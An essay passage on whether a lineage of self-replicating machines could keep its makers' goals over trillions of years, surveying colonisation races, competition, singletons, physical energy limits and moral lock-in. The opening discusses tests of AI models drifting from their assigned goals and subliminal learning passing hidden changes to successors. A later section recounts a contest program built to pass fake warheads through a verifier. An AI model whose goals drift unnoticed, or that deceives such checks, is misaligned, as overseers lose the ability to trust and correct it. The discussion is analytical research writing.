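If each generation of machines trained the next on its output, data that looked harmless might pass on the original goals, but it might also pass on an unnoticed change in the parent. Neither would pass reliably to a successor with a new design.

All of these experiments covered far shorter timescales than the persistence argument does. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that subliminal learning concerns a single round of training, whereas a lineage crossing the galaxy on Kowald's figures would go through 20,000 generations. The longest trading tests ran to somewhat more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A probe's computer producing 50 tokens a second would produce about 1.6 trillion in a thousand-year generation,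 some 16 million times as many. The trading agents also got their goals from written instructions, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to goals that a system acquires in training.

Even a perfect record in such tests would be weak evidence that a model will not drift. A model with a 1.2 per cent chance of drifting in each run would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 240 runs without drifting, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in its purchases. As with redesigns, a lineage crossing the galaxy could tolerate a risk of only about one in two million per generation. To establish that by testing alone, with the same 5 per cent chance of being wrong, researchers would need about six million runs without a failure, each lasting a thousand years.

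## Competition between successors with different goals

A lineage whose goals never drift can still lose to lineages with different goals. The rivals need not be altered copies, since two governments could launch probes with different goals in the same decade, and every copy on both sides could be perfect. The fifth premise of the persistence argument, that rivals do not displace the lineage, fails if most resources go to whichever lineage expands fastest. Machines whose goals suit expansion would then control most of the future, whatever the first makers wanted.

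### A race for unclaimed stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how such a race would shape the colonists. In the model, a seed lands at a star and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first seed to land keeps it. Hanson also assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that the race has lasted long enough for the fastest strategy to prevail at the leading edge.

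The average number of new colonies that one colony founds is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has built up, less the cost of its launching equipment, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight.

Suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one seed, doubles its resources every ten years, and loses 127 of every 128 seeds in flight. If it waits 100 years, it can launch 1,024 seeds, and on average eight survive. If it launches after 70 years, it can launch only 128 seeds, and on average one survives. A colony that launches earlier has fewer descendants, but they gain 30 years in every generation. After 1,000 generations, they reach each new star 30,000 years before the descendants of a colony that waits.

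So colonists who increase their numbers at the leading edge lose their place to colonists who give up that growth for speed. Eventually G falls to 1 there, which means that each colony launches only one seed, on average, that founds another colony. The number of seeds wasted can be enormous. Hanson calculates that if the risk per light-year is constant and all but one in a trillion ordinary seeds are lost, a million seeds that are twice as penetrating would found as many colonies as a trillion ordinary ones. Colonists facing such losses would therefore use up to a million times as many resources to make each sturdier seed.

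Such a race leaves few resources for any other purpose. In the example, a colony that spent half its resources on the welfare of its inhabitants would have to wait ten more years at every star to launch as many seeds. That is a short delay for the use of half its resources, but a line that accepted it would fall permanently behind.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. If colonists who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations. He admits largely neglecting slower waves of colonists with different values, who could use what the first wave left. That might be a great deal, since the first wave takes only what supports rapid growth. But a second wave from the same origin that moved at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have covered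 less than half the volume.

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). He gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years, and he offered the analysis as a baseline for comparing other possibilities.

### What competition might remove

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two scenarios of what competition could eliminate even without a race through space. The first involves uploads, which are emulations of human brains running on computers. An upload could buy arithmetic, language or even decision-making from specialist programs, and uploads that kept doing everything themselves would gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The result might be a rich and highly organised society of specialised modules in which nobody was conscious.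 In the second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but they have given up love, games, art and conversation for endless repetitive work, because leisure would put them at a disadvantage.

Copying would make the process fast. An upload's offspring are adults from the start, so the population could double in days. Bostrom notes that even colonists spreading at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate that grows only with the square of time, far too slowly to keep up with the population. Average income would fall until most uploads could barely afford to run, and those that spent anything on leisure would be the first to disappear.

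Some apparently useless activities have survived evolution because they advertise strength or wealth, as a peacock's tail does. Art and play might survive among machines for the same reason. Bostrom doubts this because many such displays attract mates, which self-copying machines don't need, and because an auditor could verify a machine's abilities using fewer resources.

Bostrom distinguishes between dying out and falling behind. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One puts everything it can into growth and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on things it enjoys and grows by 1.8 per cent. After 1,000 years the second group is about 56 million times richer, but its share of the total has fallen from a half to about 12 per cent. Its goals have lasted, but they do not govern most of what happens. Bostrom still regards this outcome as a disaster because of what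 could have been done with the other resources.

Accurate copying would not prevent any of this. Even if nobody's values ever changed, some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could, and their copies would come to dominate. But Bostrom says there is no strong reason to think either that evolution will tend towards these outcomes by default or that it won't.

### Racing first and spending later

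The selection Hanson describes acts only on what colonists do during the race. Carl Shulman used this point in a 2012 reply. He imagined colonists who value welfare but put off pursuing it until the expansion is over, competing with "Locusts", who care only about expanding. The first group's only handicap would be storing the extra instructions for what to do afterwards. Since engines, fuel and factories weigh far more than memory, he estimated that a probe might lose only a trillionth of its speed.

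The following table shows how much later the slower of two fronts would arrive if both left the same place at the same time, travelling at close to the speed of light.

| Slower by one part in | Delay after a billion light-years |
|---|---|
| a thousand | 1 million years |
| a million | 1,000 years |
| a billion | 1 year |
| a trillion | 9 hours |

A front that is one part in a million slower than its rival reaches every star later, by a year on a journey of a million years and by 1,000 years on a journey of a billion. These delays are tiny relative to the journey, but if whoever arrives first takes everything and the fronts differ only in speed, the slower front gets no stars.

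The faster front need not win, because other things vary, such as departure time. If the slower front left 1,000 years earlier, it would stay ahead for the whole billion light-years. With Shulman's penalty of a trillionth, a head start of nine hours would be enough.

Chance variation in travel time also helps the slower side. Suppose each side's probes stop every million light-years, and repairs, collisions and awkward distances typically make each stop about 300 years longer or shorter than planned. After 1,000 stops, arrival times on each side vary by about 9,500 years, so an average lag of 1,000 years makes little difference to which side arrives first. If one line of probes from each side heads for the same galaxy, and their variations are independent, the slower line arrives first about 47 per cent of the time.

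This protection weakens with distance. The lag grows in proportion to the number of stops, but the variation grows only with the square root of that number, so in an endless universe the slower side would eventually lose nearly everything. With these figures, that would happen only after well over 100 billion light-years, and the expansion of the universe makes most of that distance unreachable.

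*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) adds a physical reason to expect close finishes. Dust and radiation make travel increasingly dangerous near the speed of light, which sets a practical speed limit. Once both sides reach it, neither can gain by using more resources. Below that limit, the side with more resources can send equally heavy probes to the same places at higher speed and win everywhere. The weaker side could concentrate on a few targets, but it would have to keep them secret, or the stronger side could match it.

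A group can also reach a distant destination sooner by gathering resources nearby first than by leaving for it immediately. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources flies 200 light-years in 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years if it flew directly, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. If it gathers for less than seven years, it won't have enough resources to win, and if it gathers for more than 40, the rival's lead will be too large. The richer group could use the same method, so the example doesn't show that poorer groups usually win.

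Sandberg doesn't expect colonisation to waste much, because even very fast expansion needs only a small part of the resources it would reach. His disagreement with Hanson depends largely on how far probes can fly between stops. Hanson assumes short flights with many stops, so selection acts over many generations. Sandberg considers probes that fly straight to distant galaxies, which involves few generations. Nobody has built either kind of probe, but if long flights are practical, the wasteful expansion Hanson describes is much less likely.

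Hanson accepted that Shulman's strategy could work for colonists with enough foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human. That is true of a stored directive, but storage may not be the main burden. Selection does not favor a goal that has no effect during the race, so the lineage has to preserve it by other means. If that requires original minds to judge difficult cases, or long checks before each redesign, the delay could be far more than a trillionth, and a lineage that made no effort to preserve its goals would avoid it.

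### Dividing the sky

If the two groups in the race had agreed beforehand to take half the sky each, their speeds would hardly matter. The slower group would still get all of its half. At a distance of a billion light-years, it would arrive 1,000 years later than the faster group, a delay of about a millionth of the travel time.

The agreement would be hard to enforce. Hanson thinks property rights in empty stars are especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling near the speed of light, since nobody can catch a seed that turns towards the wrong half. The two sides would have to build the agreement into their probes and let each other inspect them before launch. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses a similar idea, in which rivals jointly build robots to enforce their treaties. It also describes a 2015 contest that shows how this could go wrong. Entrants had to write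 a program that appeared to check nuclear warheads correctly but would accept fakes, and the winning program did so by changing the number of bytes it analysed.

A group that expected to win everything would also have little reason to accept half, so an agreement is most likely while neither side knows which is faster, probably long before launch.

Easy defence would let a slower lineage keep the stars it had already reached, but would not help it reach empty ones first. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that occupied stars are easy to defend against invaders, and his colonists still race. Shulman's strategy needs good defences so that his colonists can hold what they have won once they stop expanding and start to spend their resources on welfare.

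Sandberg suggests that defenders could threaten to destroy their own resources. An attacker who expected to find nothing left would expect to gain nothing from the effort of attacking. This should deter attackers who want to use the resources themselves, but he notes that it would not deter those with other aims. For example, a rival that only wanted stars used up would still achieve its goal if the defenders used them up first.

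Nobody knows whether defence would have the advantage. One commenter on the transcript of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance at about 80 per cent and concluded that unrestrained competition with locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20 per cent on average. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people make such claims about war in space. The commenter's figure also assumes that the race for empty stars would reduce that value very little.

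War may not be fatal to the less efficient side either. Bostrom points out that intelligent rivals, unlike competing plants, can form alliances. If advanced minds could prove that they were permanently committed to an alliance, some of those who cared about welfare might join the winning side in return for lasting protection, although this would be a risky way to preserve their goal.

### When good aims are a handicap

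In his July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith supposes that people have solved the technical problem of giving AI systems the goals they intend. AI systems would do nearly all the work, but human values might still direct it. Good values could then lose in two ways, which require different remedies.

In an arms race, every side would prefer smaller arsenals, but each builds more because the others do. All sides would gain from an agreement, and better technology may make agreements easier to reach. Wasteful colonisation could be a similar problem if everybody wanted to use the galaxies for something and would rather travel more slowly.

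An agreement won't help if one side values the waste itself. Carlsmith's "locust-like" agents value consuming resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. An agent that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people or paperclips would have nothing left to use if it did the same. This is a counterexample to what Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power and differ only in how they use it.

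Shulman's reply relies on a version of that assumption. It works well against rivals whose advantage comes from leaving out some stored goals, but less well against rivals who gain by destroying things that other colonists want to keep. Carlsmith gives several other ways in which values might be a handicap:

- Some agents won't lie or steal.
- The most effective strategy may cause suffering, which only some agents mind.
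- Some agents have fragile humans to protect.
- Some want to think carefully before acting, and others don't.
- Some pay to prevent value drift, and others let their successors want whatever they like.

The last item is a problem for the persistence argument, because the precautions that protect a lineage from internal change could also weaken it against rivals. How much they weaken it depends on the precaution. Storing twenty-five copies of a program takes few resources, but a ban on new kinds of reasoning might be a significant handicap.

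A lineage's first goals can survive competition even if they aren't good. A lineage built only to spread would already be a locust, so other locusts would pose little danger to its goals. The goals most at risk are those that a lineage must pursue during the race, such as leaving living worlds alone. If protecting such a world means giving up a useful planet, the lineage can't postpone that loss until after the race.

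### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed more people from the same area of land. When the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, and over thousands of years almost everyone became a farmer, although nobody was in a position to choose this for humanity as a whole.

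Modern life may make competition seem weaker than it will be later, because many people have far more than they need to survive and technology changes too quickly for the most competitive way of using it to spread everywhere. Assadi argues that if growth and invention eventually slow, selection could have much longer to act on a stable set of technologies.

Humanity might avoid an evolutionary future in three ways: a world government could forbid practices that are advantageous but unwanted, separate powers could agree among themselves to avoid them, or defence could be so strong that each group could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

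P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers. If the three probabilities were 60, 60 and 50 per cent, the lower bound would be 18 per cent. If all three were about 21 per cent, it would be below 1 per cent. Putting them that low may require more confidence than it seems to, because the second and third probabilities apply to a world where the earlier remedies have already failed. People who couldn't form a government might be worse than average at keeping agreements, so it would be easy to put the second figure too low.

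The bound also doesn't measure how bad the result would be. Assadi defines an evolutionary future by whether anyone would have chosen it, and allows that it could turn out well.

A universe shaped by competition might still contain things people value, because some of them may be useful in competition. Carlsmith points out that even locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep learning. If any mind that models itself and the world is conscious to some degree, a universe full of locusts would contain a great deal of consciousness. Cooperation might survive because it helps competitors succeed. Competitors might also keep changing their strategies, which would make such a world more varied than one filled with copies of a single thing.

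He finds some of these hopes more convincing than others. The link between intelligence and consciousness is an open question, but it is harder to see why competition would produce kindness towards the weak, who have nothing to offer in return. When selection favours one quality strongly enough, others that used to accompany it can disappear. He thinks a world of unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad.

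Even if locusts turned out to be conscious, cooperative and interesting, this would not support the fifth premise, because they would still have displaced the first makers' goals. A convergence of values would help more, because lineages that came to share the same goals would have no reason to fight over them. Assadi discusses whether better information, or moral truths accessible to reason, might eventually bring people to agree. But a lineage would keep its first goals through such a convergence only if they already matched the values that everyone came to share.

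### A single authority

Bostrom thinks if competition tends towards these outcomes, only a singleton could prevent them. A singleton is a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a universally shared moral code that ensured its own enforcement.

A singleton could tax uploads that gave up their leisure and use the money to support those that kept it. It could keep this policy indefinitely because it would have no neighbours to compete with. A single country with the same policy would protect leisure inside its borders, but it would produce less than its neighbours and might eventually have to abandon the policy or lose its independence.

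Bostrom suggests that a singleton could extend its authority across space by giving every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws. These laws would require colonists to give their offspring the same desire, and would make the checks on new colonists stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of a defection kept falling towards zero. Like goal preservation, this depends on being able to vouch for successors. That might be easier for a singleton because it would have no rivals racing it, so it could delay colonisation until its methods were good enough.

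Rules governing colonization would have to be in place early. Hanson argues that while the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, a later and richer expedition can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows, fast colonists with varied goals can get too far away for threats or rewards to reach them. Sandberg warns that poor rules, or none, could lead to major waste if the colonists lost contact before anyone improved the rules.

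A singleton would also have to last. Assadi points out that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. A singleton removes rivals inside its territory, but it would still have to prevent new ones from arising among its members, and it might one day meet civilisations from elsewhere.

The features that would make a singleton effective would also make it dangerous. Bostrom warns that it could increase the risk of permanent worldwide oppression, since a cruel government with no outside enemies and no internal opposition might never fall. Carlsmith also warns of stagnation, incompetence and uniformity, and notes that people who support central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it. He still thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition,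 at least to hold back locust-like values.

A singleton with narrow powers might be less dangerous. Bostrom says it could be a minimal structure that hardly disturbed its inhabitants' lives. For example, it might only divide up territory and forbid attacks, leaving each lineage to pursue its own goals at its own pace. But it would still have to inspect every probe before launch and stop any that might break the rules, and an authority with that much power might not limit itself to enforcing those rules.

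## How long matter and energy allow

A lineage with no rivals left still needs energy to run its machines and matter to rebuild them. The sixth premise of the persistence argument is that it will have enough of both. It very probably would for millions of years, and there is a good case that it would for trillions, but not that it would forever.

### From Earth to the last stars

Natural disasters are the nearest limit. Forethought cites an estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance of ending human civilisation this century. If that chance stayed the same every century, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Machines should do much better. They wouldn't catch diseases. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years and kill plants, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored fuel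 until the sky cleared.

The Sun is a firmer limit for anything that stays on Earth. Forethought estimates that complex life will end in 1 to 2 billion years and the planet in 7 to 8 billion. Adams and Laughlin (1996), in *A Dying Universe*, are less sure that the Sun will swallow the Earth. As the Sun swells, it will also lose mass, which will widen the Earth's orbit, and in the best-guess calculation they cite, the planet escapes. If it doesn't, friction will drag it deep into the Sun in about 50 years. Either way, a lineage of machines would have to leave Earth to last much longer.

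Other galaxies can also be reached only for a limited time. Gravity holds together the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, but the space between such groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that after about 150 billion years even light will not be able to cross from one group to the next. Earlier estimates were 100 and 175 billion years. For ships limited to 2 per cent of the speed of light, the cut-off comes after about 80 billion years.

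| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| End of complex life on Earth | 1 to 2 billion |
| Sun swells and may swallow the Earth | 7 to 8 billion |
| Groups of galaxies become isolated | about 150 billion |
| Normal star formation ends | 1 to 100 trillion |
| Most dead stars have escaped from the galaxy | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Protons decay, if they do | 10^30 to 10^40 |
| Black holes evaporate | 10^60 to 10^100 |

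A lineage without competitors need not hurry to leave. Ord estimates that light setting out now could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that each year of delay puts one five-billionth of them out of reach. Waiting a million years to check the probes' copying and goals would lose 0.02 per cent of those galaxies. Waiting a billion years would lose about 20 per cent, and ten billion about 80 per cent.

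The smallest stars burn for around ten trillion years, and Adams and Laughlin expect ordinary stars to be gone by about 10^14 years. But energy will remain, because stars release less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. Brown dwarfs, which are too small to have burned their hydrogen, will hold nearly a tenth of the mass in dead and failed stars. Extracting any of this energy would take formidable engineering, but a lineage of machines that managed it could far outlast the stars.

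Matter itself may not last. Some theories predict that protons eventually decay, and Adams and Laughlin assume that they do. Nobody has seen it happen, and experiments put the proton's lifetime above 10^34 years for the most closely studied kinds of decay. If the lifetime is 10^37 years, a dead star as heavy as the Sun would give off at most about 570 watts as it slowly disappeared. Black holes would keep radiating long afterwards, but there would be no ordinary matter left to build machines from.

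### The energy needed to correct errors

Keeping a program intact uses energy even if the machine does nothing else. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information gives off heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Before the erasure, a memory cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. But physical laws don't allow two different histories of a closed system to end in exactly the same state. The difference has to survive somewhere, and it goes into the surroundings as heat.

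Error correction erases information because it turns several patterns into one. If a machine keeps three copies of a bit, then 111, 110, 101 and 011 all become 111, and nothing in the memory shows which copy was wrong. Sandberg (2014) notes in a mailing-list message, *for the fermi paradox fans*, that a majority vote avoids this loss only if it also produces two extra bits so that the original three can be reconstructed. A machine could keep those extra bits, but each vote would use up more blank memory, and once the memory was full the machine would have to start erasing. Keeping three copies also means correcting about three times as many flips as would occur in one.

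The store described earlier holds 25 copies of a 10^15-bit program, or 2.5 × 10^16 bits. One bit in a thousand flips each year, which makes 2.5 × 10^13 errors. To correct them, the machine has to erase the information about which bits flipped, which amounts to 0.0114 bits for every bit in the store, or about 2.8 × 10^14 bits a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the present temperature of empty space, erasing each bit of this information takes at least 2.9 × 10^-23 joules, so the minimum is about 10^-8 joules a year. Over a trillion years that comes to about 10,000 joules, the energy in a little more than half a gram of sugar.

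No real machine would come near this minimum. A machine has to read all 25 copies to find the errors, and practical circuits use far more energy than the minimum so that they work quickly and reliably. If reading and comparing each bit took 10^-11 joules, roughly what ordinary computer memory needs, a yearly vote would take 250,000 joules, some 30 trillion times the minimum. The machine must also stay cold and replace worn parts. Even so, memory would take a very small part of a lineage's energy. A trillion years of voting at that rate would use only the energy from fusing about 400 kilograms of hydrogen, while Freitas's probe needed some ten million tonnes of fuel for a single journey.

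But a finite supply of energy can't sustain a fixed yearly use forever. If a lineage converted the Sun's entire mass into energy, it could power the yearly vote for about 7 × 10^41 years, or for 2 × 10^55 years if the vote used only Landauer's minimum. To continue forever, the lineage would have to reduce its yearly energy use so quickly that all its future use added up to a finite amount, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2.

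### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to do this. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, set out his reasoning before arguing against it. Dyson supposed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of. He also supposed that an exact copy at a lower temperature would have the same experiences, only more slowly, so that halving the temperature would halve the speed of thought. This gives two rules:

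moments of experience per second = f T

energy used per second = k f Q T²

T is now the temperature of the mind, and f is about 1/300, so that a person at 300 kelvin has roughly one moment of experience a second. Q measures the mind's complexity by the disorder each moment creates, and is about 10^23 for a human. Dividing the second rule by the first gives an energy of kQT for each moment, so a colder mind gets more moments from the same energy.

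A mind that thinks continuously can't keep lowering its temperature forever, because it has to get rid of its waste heat. The heat it produces is proportional to T², where T is its temperature, but the most it can radiate is proportional to T³. Below some temperature, it would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. Dyson proposed that the mind hibernate, thinking for a while and then sleeping while its radiators continued to work. The sleeps would grow longer as the universe aged.

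Suppose the temperature falls as t^(−p), where t is time, and the fraction of time spent awake falls in the same proportion. Experience then accumulates at a rate proportional to t^(−2p), and the mind uses energy at a rate proportional to t^(−3p). Total experience is infinite if p is no more than 1/2, and total energy is finite if p is more than 1/3, so any value between the two satisfies both.

If p = 0.4, then each time the universe becomes 100,000 times older, the mind becomes a hundred times colder, thinks a hundred times more slowly when awake, and is awake for a hundredth as much of the time. It therefore has a ten-thousandth as many thoughts a year, but 100,000 times as many years, so its total experience grows about tenfold. Its remaining fuel falls to a tenth over the same period but never runs out, so the thinking never ends.

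### What accelerating expansion changes

Dyson's scheme needs surroundings that keep getting colder without limit, but accelerating expansion prevents this. In a universe that accelerates steadily, nothing beyond a certain distance can ever reach a given observer. The boundary at that distance, called a horizon, gives off very faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 10^-30 kelvin. Ord estimates that the radiation left over from the Big Bang will cool to that temperature in around 1.4 trillion years, after which space will get no colder. A refrigerator could cool a mind further, but it would use more energy than the cooling saved.

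A lowest possible temperature sets a minimum energy for each moment of experience, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of moments. By Dyson's rules, one joule at 10^-30 kelvin would sustain more than 10^22 years of human-like experience, but each moment would take about 10^25 years. If protons last 10^37 years, the mind would experience only about 33,000 of those human-like years before it fell apart. A warmer mind would have more thoughts in that time but use more energy on each.

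Acceleration also limits how far a structure can spread. Some plans for endless survival have machines grow as the universe does, but Ord calculates that, in the isolated future, anything more than about 17.3 billion light-years away can never return. Dyson had assumed from the start that the supply of energy would be finite, so that limit is not what defeats his argument. *Forecast for the Next Eon* uses an imaginary civilisation to show how much depends on the expansion. Its astronomers believe they live in an open universe with infinitely many galaxies and excellent prospects for survival, until new evidence shows that a cosmological constant (a fixed energy of empty space, which causes acceleration) dominates it.

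Nobody knows whether the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating as it does now. That depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. A cosmological constant has a w of exactly −1, and Ord reports measurements within about 10 per cent of that. If w were between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would still accelerate and only a finite number of galaxies would be reachable. If w stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. If w were above −1/3, the limit on travel would disappear, and Ord thinks Dyson's scheme might just be possible. In 2024 and 2025, the DESI galaxy survey reported hints that dark energy is changing, but the evidence was not strong enough to count as a discovery.

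### Objections that don't depend on acceleration

Krauss and Starkman argue that the scheme would fail in any universe that expands forever. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break. If it breaks while everyone is asleep, nobody will wake to repair it. Spare clocks would help, but a lineage with a finite amount of matter can make only so many, and eventually they will all fail during the same hibernation, just as any finite memory will eventually have too many faults at once to recover.

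A cold mind also loses thermal contact with its surroundings. Krauss and Starkman calculate that any object will receive only a finite number of photons from the Big Bang's radiation, so it will probably receive its last one at some point. A computer that works slowly enough and erases nothing can in principle avoid giving off heat, but only while it is in thermal contact with something at a steady temperature.

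Their most general objection concerns memory. A mind built from finitely many particles can store only so much, so it must erase old memories to form new ones, and each erasure gives off heat. Each loss of heat leaves a machine without new fuel in a lower energy state. A finite machine has finitely many such states, so it must eventually reach the lowest. If it never erased anything, it would repeat itself, for the same reason that a closed computer with finite memory does. Krauss and Starkman write that such an existence might be possible, "even nirvana", but they decline to call it life.

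Repetition is a more serious problem for Dyson than for the persistence argument, because he wanted an endless supply of new thoughts. A lineage whose goal was to guard a monument could repeat the same patrols and repairs for as long as it had fuel and still be pursuing its goal. A lineage that was supposed to keep discovering new theorems would eventually have found every theorem it had room to write down.

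Krauss and Starkman mention a few ways out, such as creating new universes and sending information into them, but consider these far more speculative than the rest. They put the limit on a civilisation's life at more than 10^50 to 10^100 years, and add that the death of stars and the decay of matter may be more pressing. Adams and Laughlin describe a danger that could arise at any time. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, it could change to a lower one and alter the constants of physics everywhere the change reached.

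### Meeting other civilisations

Others might compete for the fuel long before it runs short. Forethought argues that an institution that dominated the Earth could prevent any rival from arising there, but that alien civilisations are an exception because they might be at least as powerful as the institution when the two first met. It considers them the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable society over billions or trillions of years. The outcome would then depend largely on whether occupied stars are easy to defend, as it would with rivals from Earth.

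Forethought's estimate, taken from a 2022 model by Tristan Cook, is that the first sight of another civilisation is probably billions of years away, even with assumptions quite favourable to aliens. That is reassuring for the claim that goals could last millions of years, but much less so for the claim that they could last trillions.

The night sky gives some further evidence. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports a calculation by the astronomer David Kipping, who extends Tipler's argument to the whole universe. If self-replicating probes spread at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in 240,000 had launched any. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Kipping infers that such launches must be extraordinarily rare, at about 10^-20 per star per billion years. People could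 hardly have evolved in a galaxy that probes had already transformed, so finding ours untouched is only weak evidence about the others.

Even at that rate, a lineage would not be the only one. Ord estimates that light from Earth could still reach between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. At Kipping's rate, those stars would produce between 10 and 1,000 launches every billion years.

Anyone in the path of a fast-spreading civilisation might have little warning. Ord points out that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light has already come halfway by the time anyone at the destination can see that it has set out. At 90 per cent, it has come nine-tenths of the way. Ignoring the expansion of space, light from a departure a billion light-years away would arrive about 110 million years before ships travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and about 10 million years before ships travelling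 at 99 per cent.

The isolation of the galaxy groups would end this danger. Forethought notes that if a single institution controlled a whole group by then, it would never meet outsiders again. It would also lose touch with the rest of its own lineage. Ord thinks neighbouring groups could exchange messages hundreds of times before they separated, which would let them compare their programs and settle differences. Afterwards a disaster in one group could not spread to another, but no group could send a clean copy of the program to one whose goals had drifted. Each group would have to preserve the original goals alone while the stars burned for perhaps another 10^14 years, more than 600 times as long as the whole period before isolation.

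## Whether the first goals ought to last

Once the groups of galaxies had lost contact, nobody outside a group could tell its machines that their goals were wrong. Redundant storage, restored judges and careful checks on successors protect morally mistaken goals just as effectively as good ones. So even if a lineage could keep its first goals for a trillion years, it might be better for those goals to change.

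### Mistakes that the makers can't see

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that kept slaves, subjugated women or punished prisoners with great cruelty. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that these practices came from prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, and that even the victims often didn't see them as wrong. If Roman senators had launched von Neumann probes programmed with their laws, the probes might still be founding slave estates around other stars.

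The two philosophers think the present world contains a moral catastrophe too. People with many different moral outlooks would agree, though they would name different catastrophes. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care equally about all nations point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Others point to the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms. Anyone who holds one of these views must accept that a great many people alive today, including many who might build successors, are badly wrong about something important.

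Until now, moral mistakes have tended to fade partly because the people who made them died. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes technologies that could remove this limit. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. He would never have needed a successor, and without outside interference his regime could have lasted indefinitely.

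Max Planck thought that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances in the same way, a society that chose its children's values would lose this source of progress, even without a dictator. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to remain certain whatever evidence turned up, and social pressure could lead ordinary people to make their belief in the moral opinions of their time permanent.

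### A narrow target

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes both essays, illustrates how much could be at stake. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but the future it then gets is only a tenth as good as it could be. Removing the risk of catastrophe would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible if humanity avoids catastrophe would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, 36 times as much. The figures are illustrative, but he says they are close to his own views.

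Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the low second figure by arguing that very good futures are a narrow target. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war, very little suffering and a restored natural world. This future might still fall far short of the best feasible one in ways its inhabitants never noticed. It might be much too small. Its people might treat digital minds as property, or misunderstand wellbeing and fill their computers with simple bliss when knowledge and friendship matter too.

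In their model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures score at least half that. One serious fault is enough to ruin a future, since four factors of 0.9 and a fifth of 0.05 give a product of about 0.03.

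This measure of value has implications that many people would reject. If a future is less than half as valuable as the best one, a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction is better than getting the lesser future for certain. Someone who would choose the common-sense utopia over that gamble must value futures differently.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it is hard to find a plausible view on which great futures are easy to reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, a paradise that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value that all the reachable galaxies could. If the value of the whole universe has an upper limit, humanity's contribution is probably too small to bring it noticeably closer. A limit on humanity's own contribution would be easier to approach. But if good and bad things have separate limits, a small amount of badness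 can still spoil the result, because additional good things add little value near the limit while the first bad things count in full.

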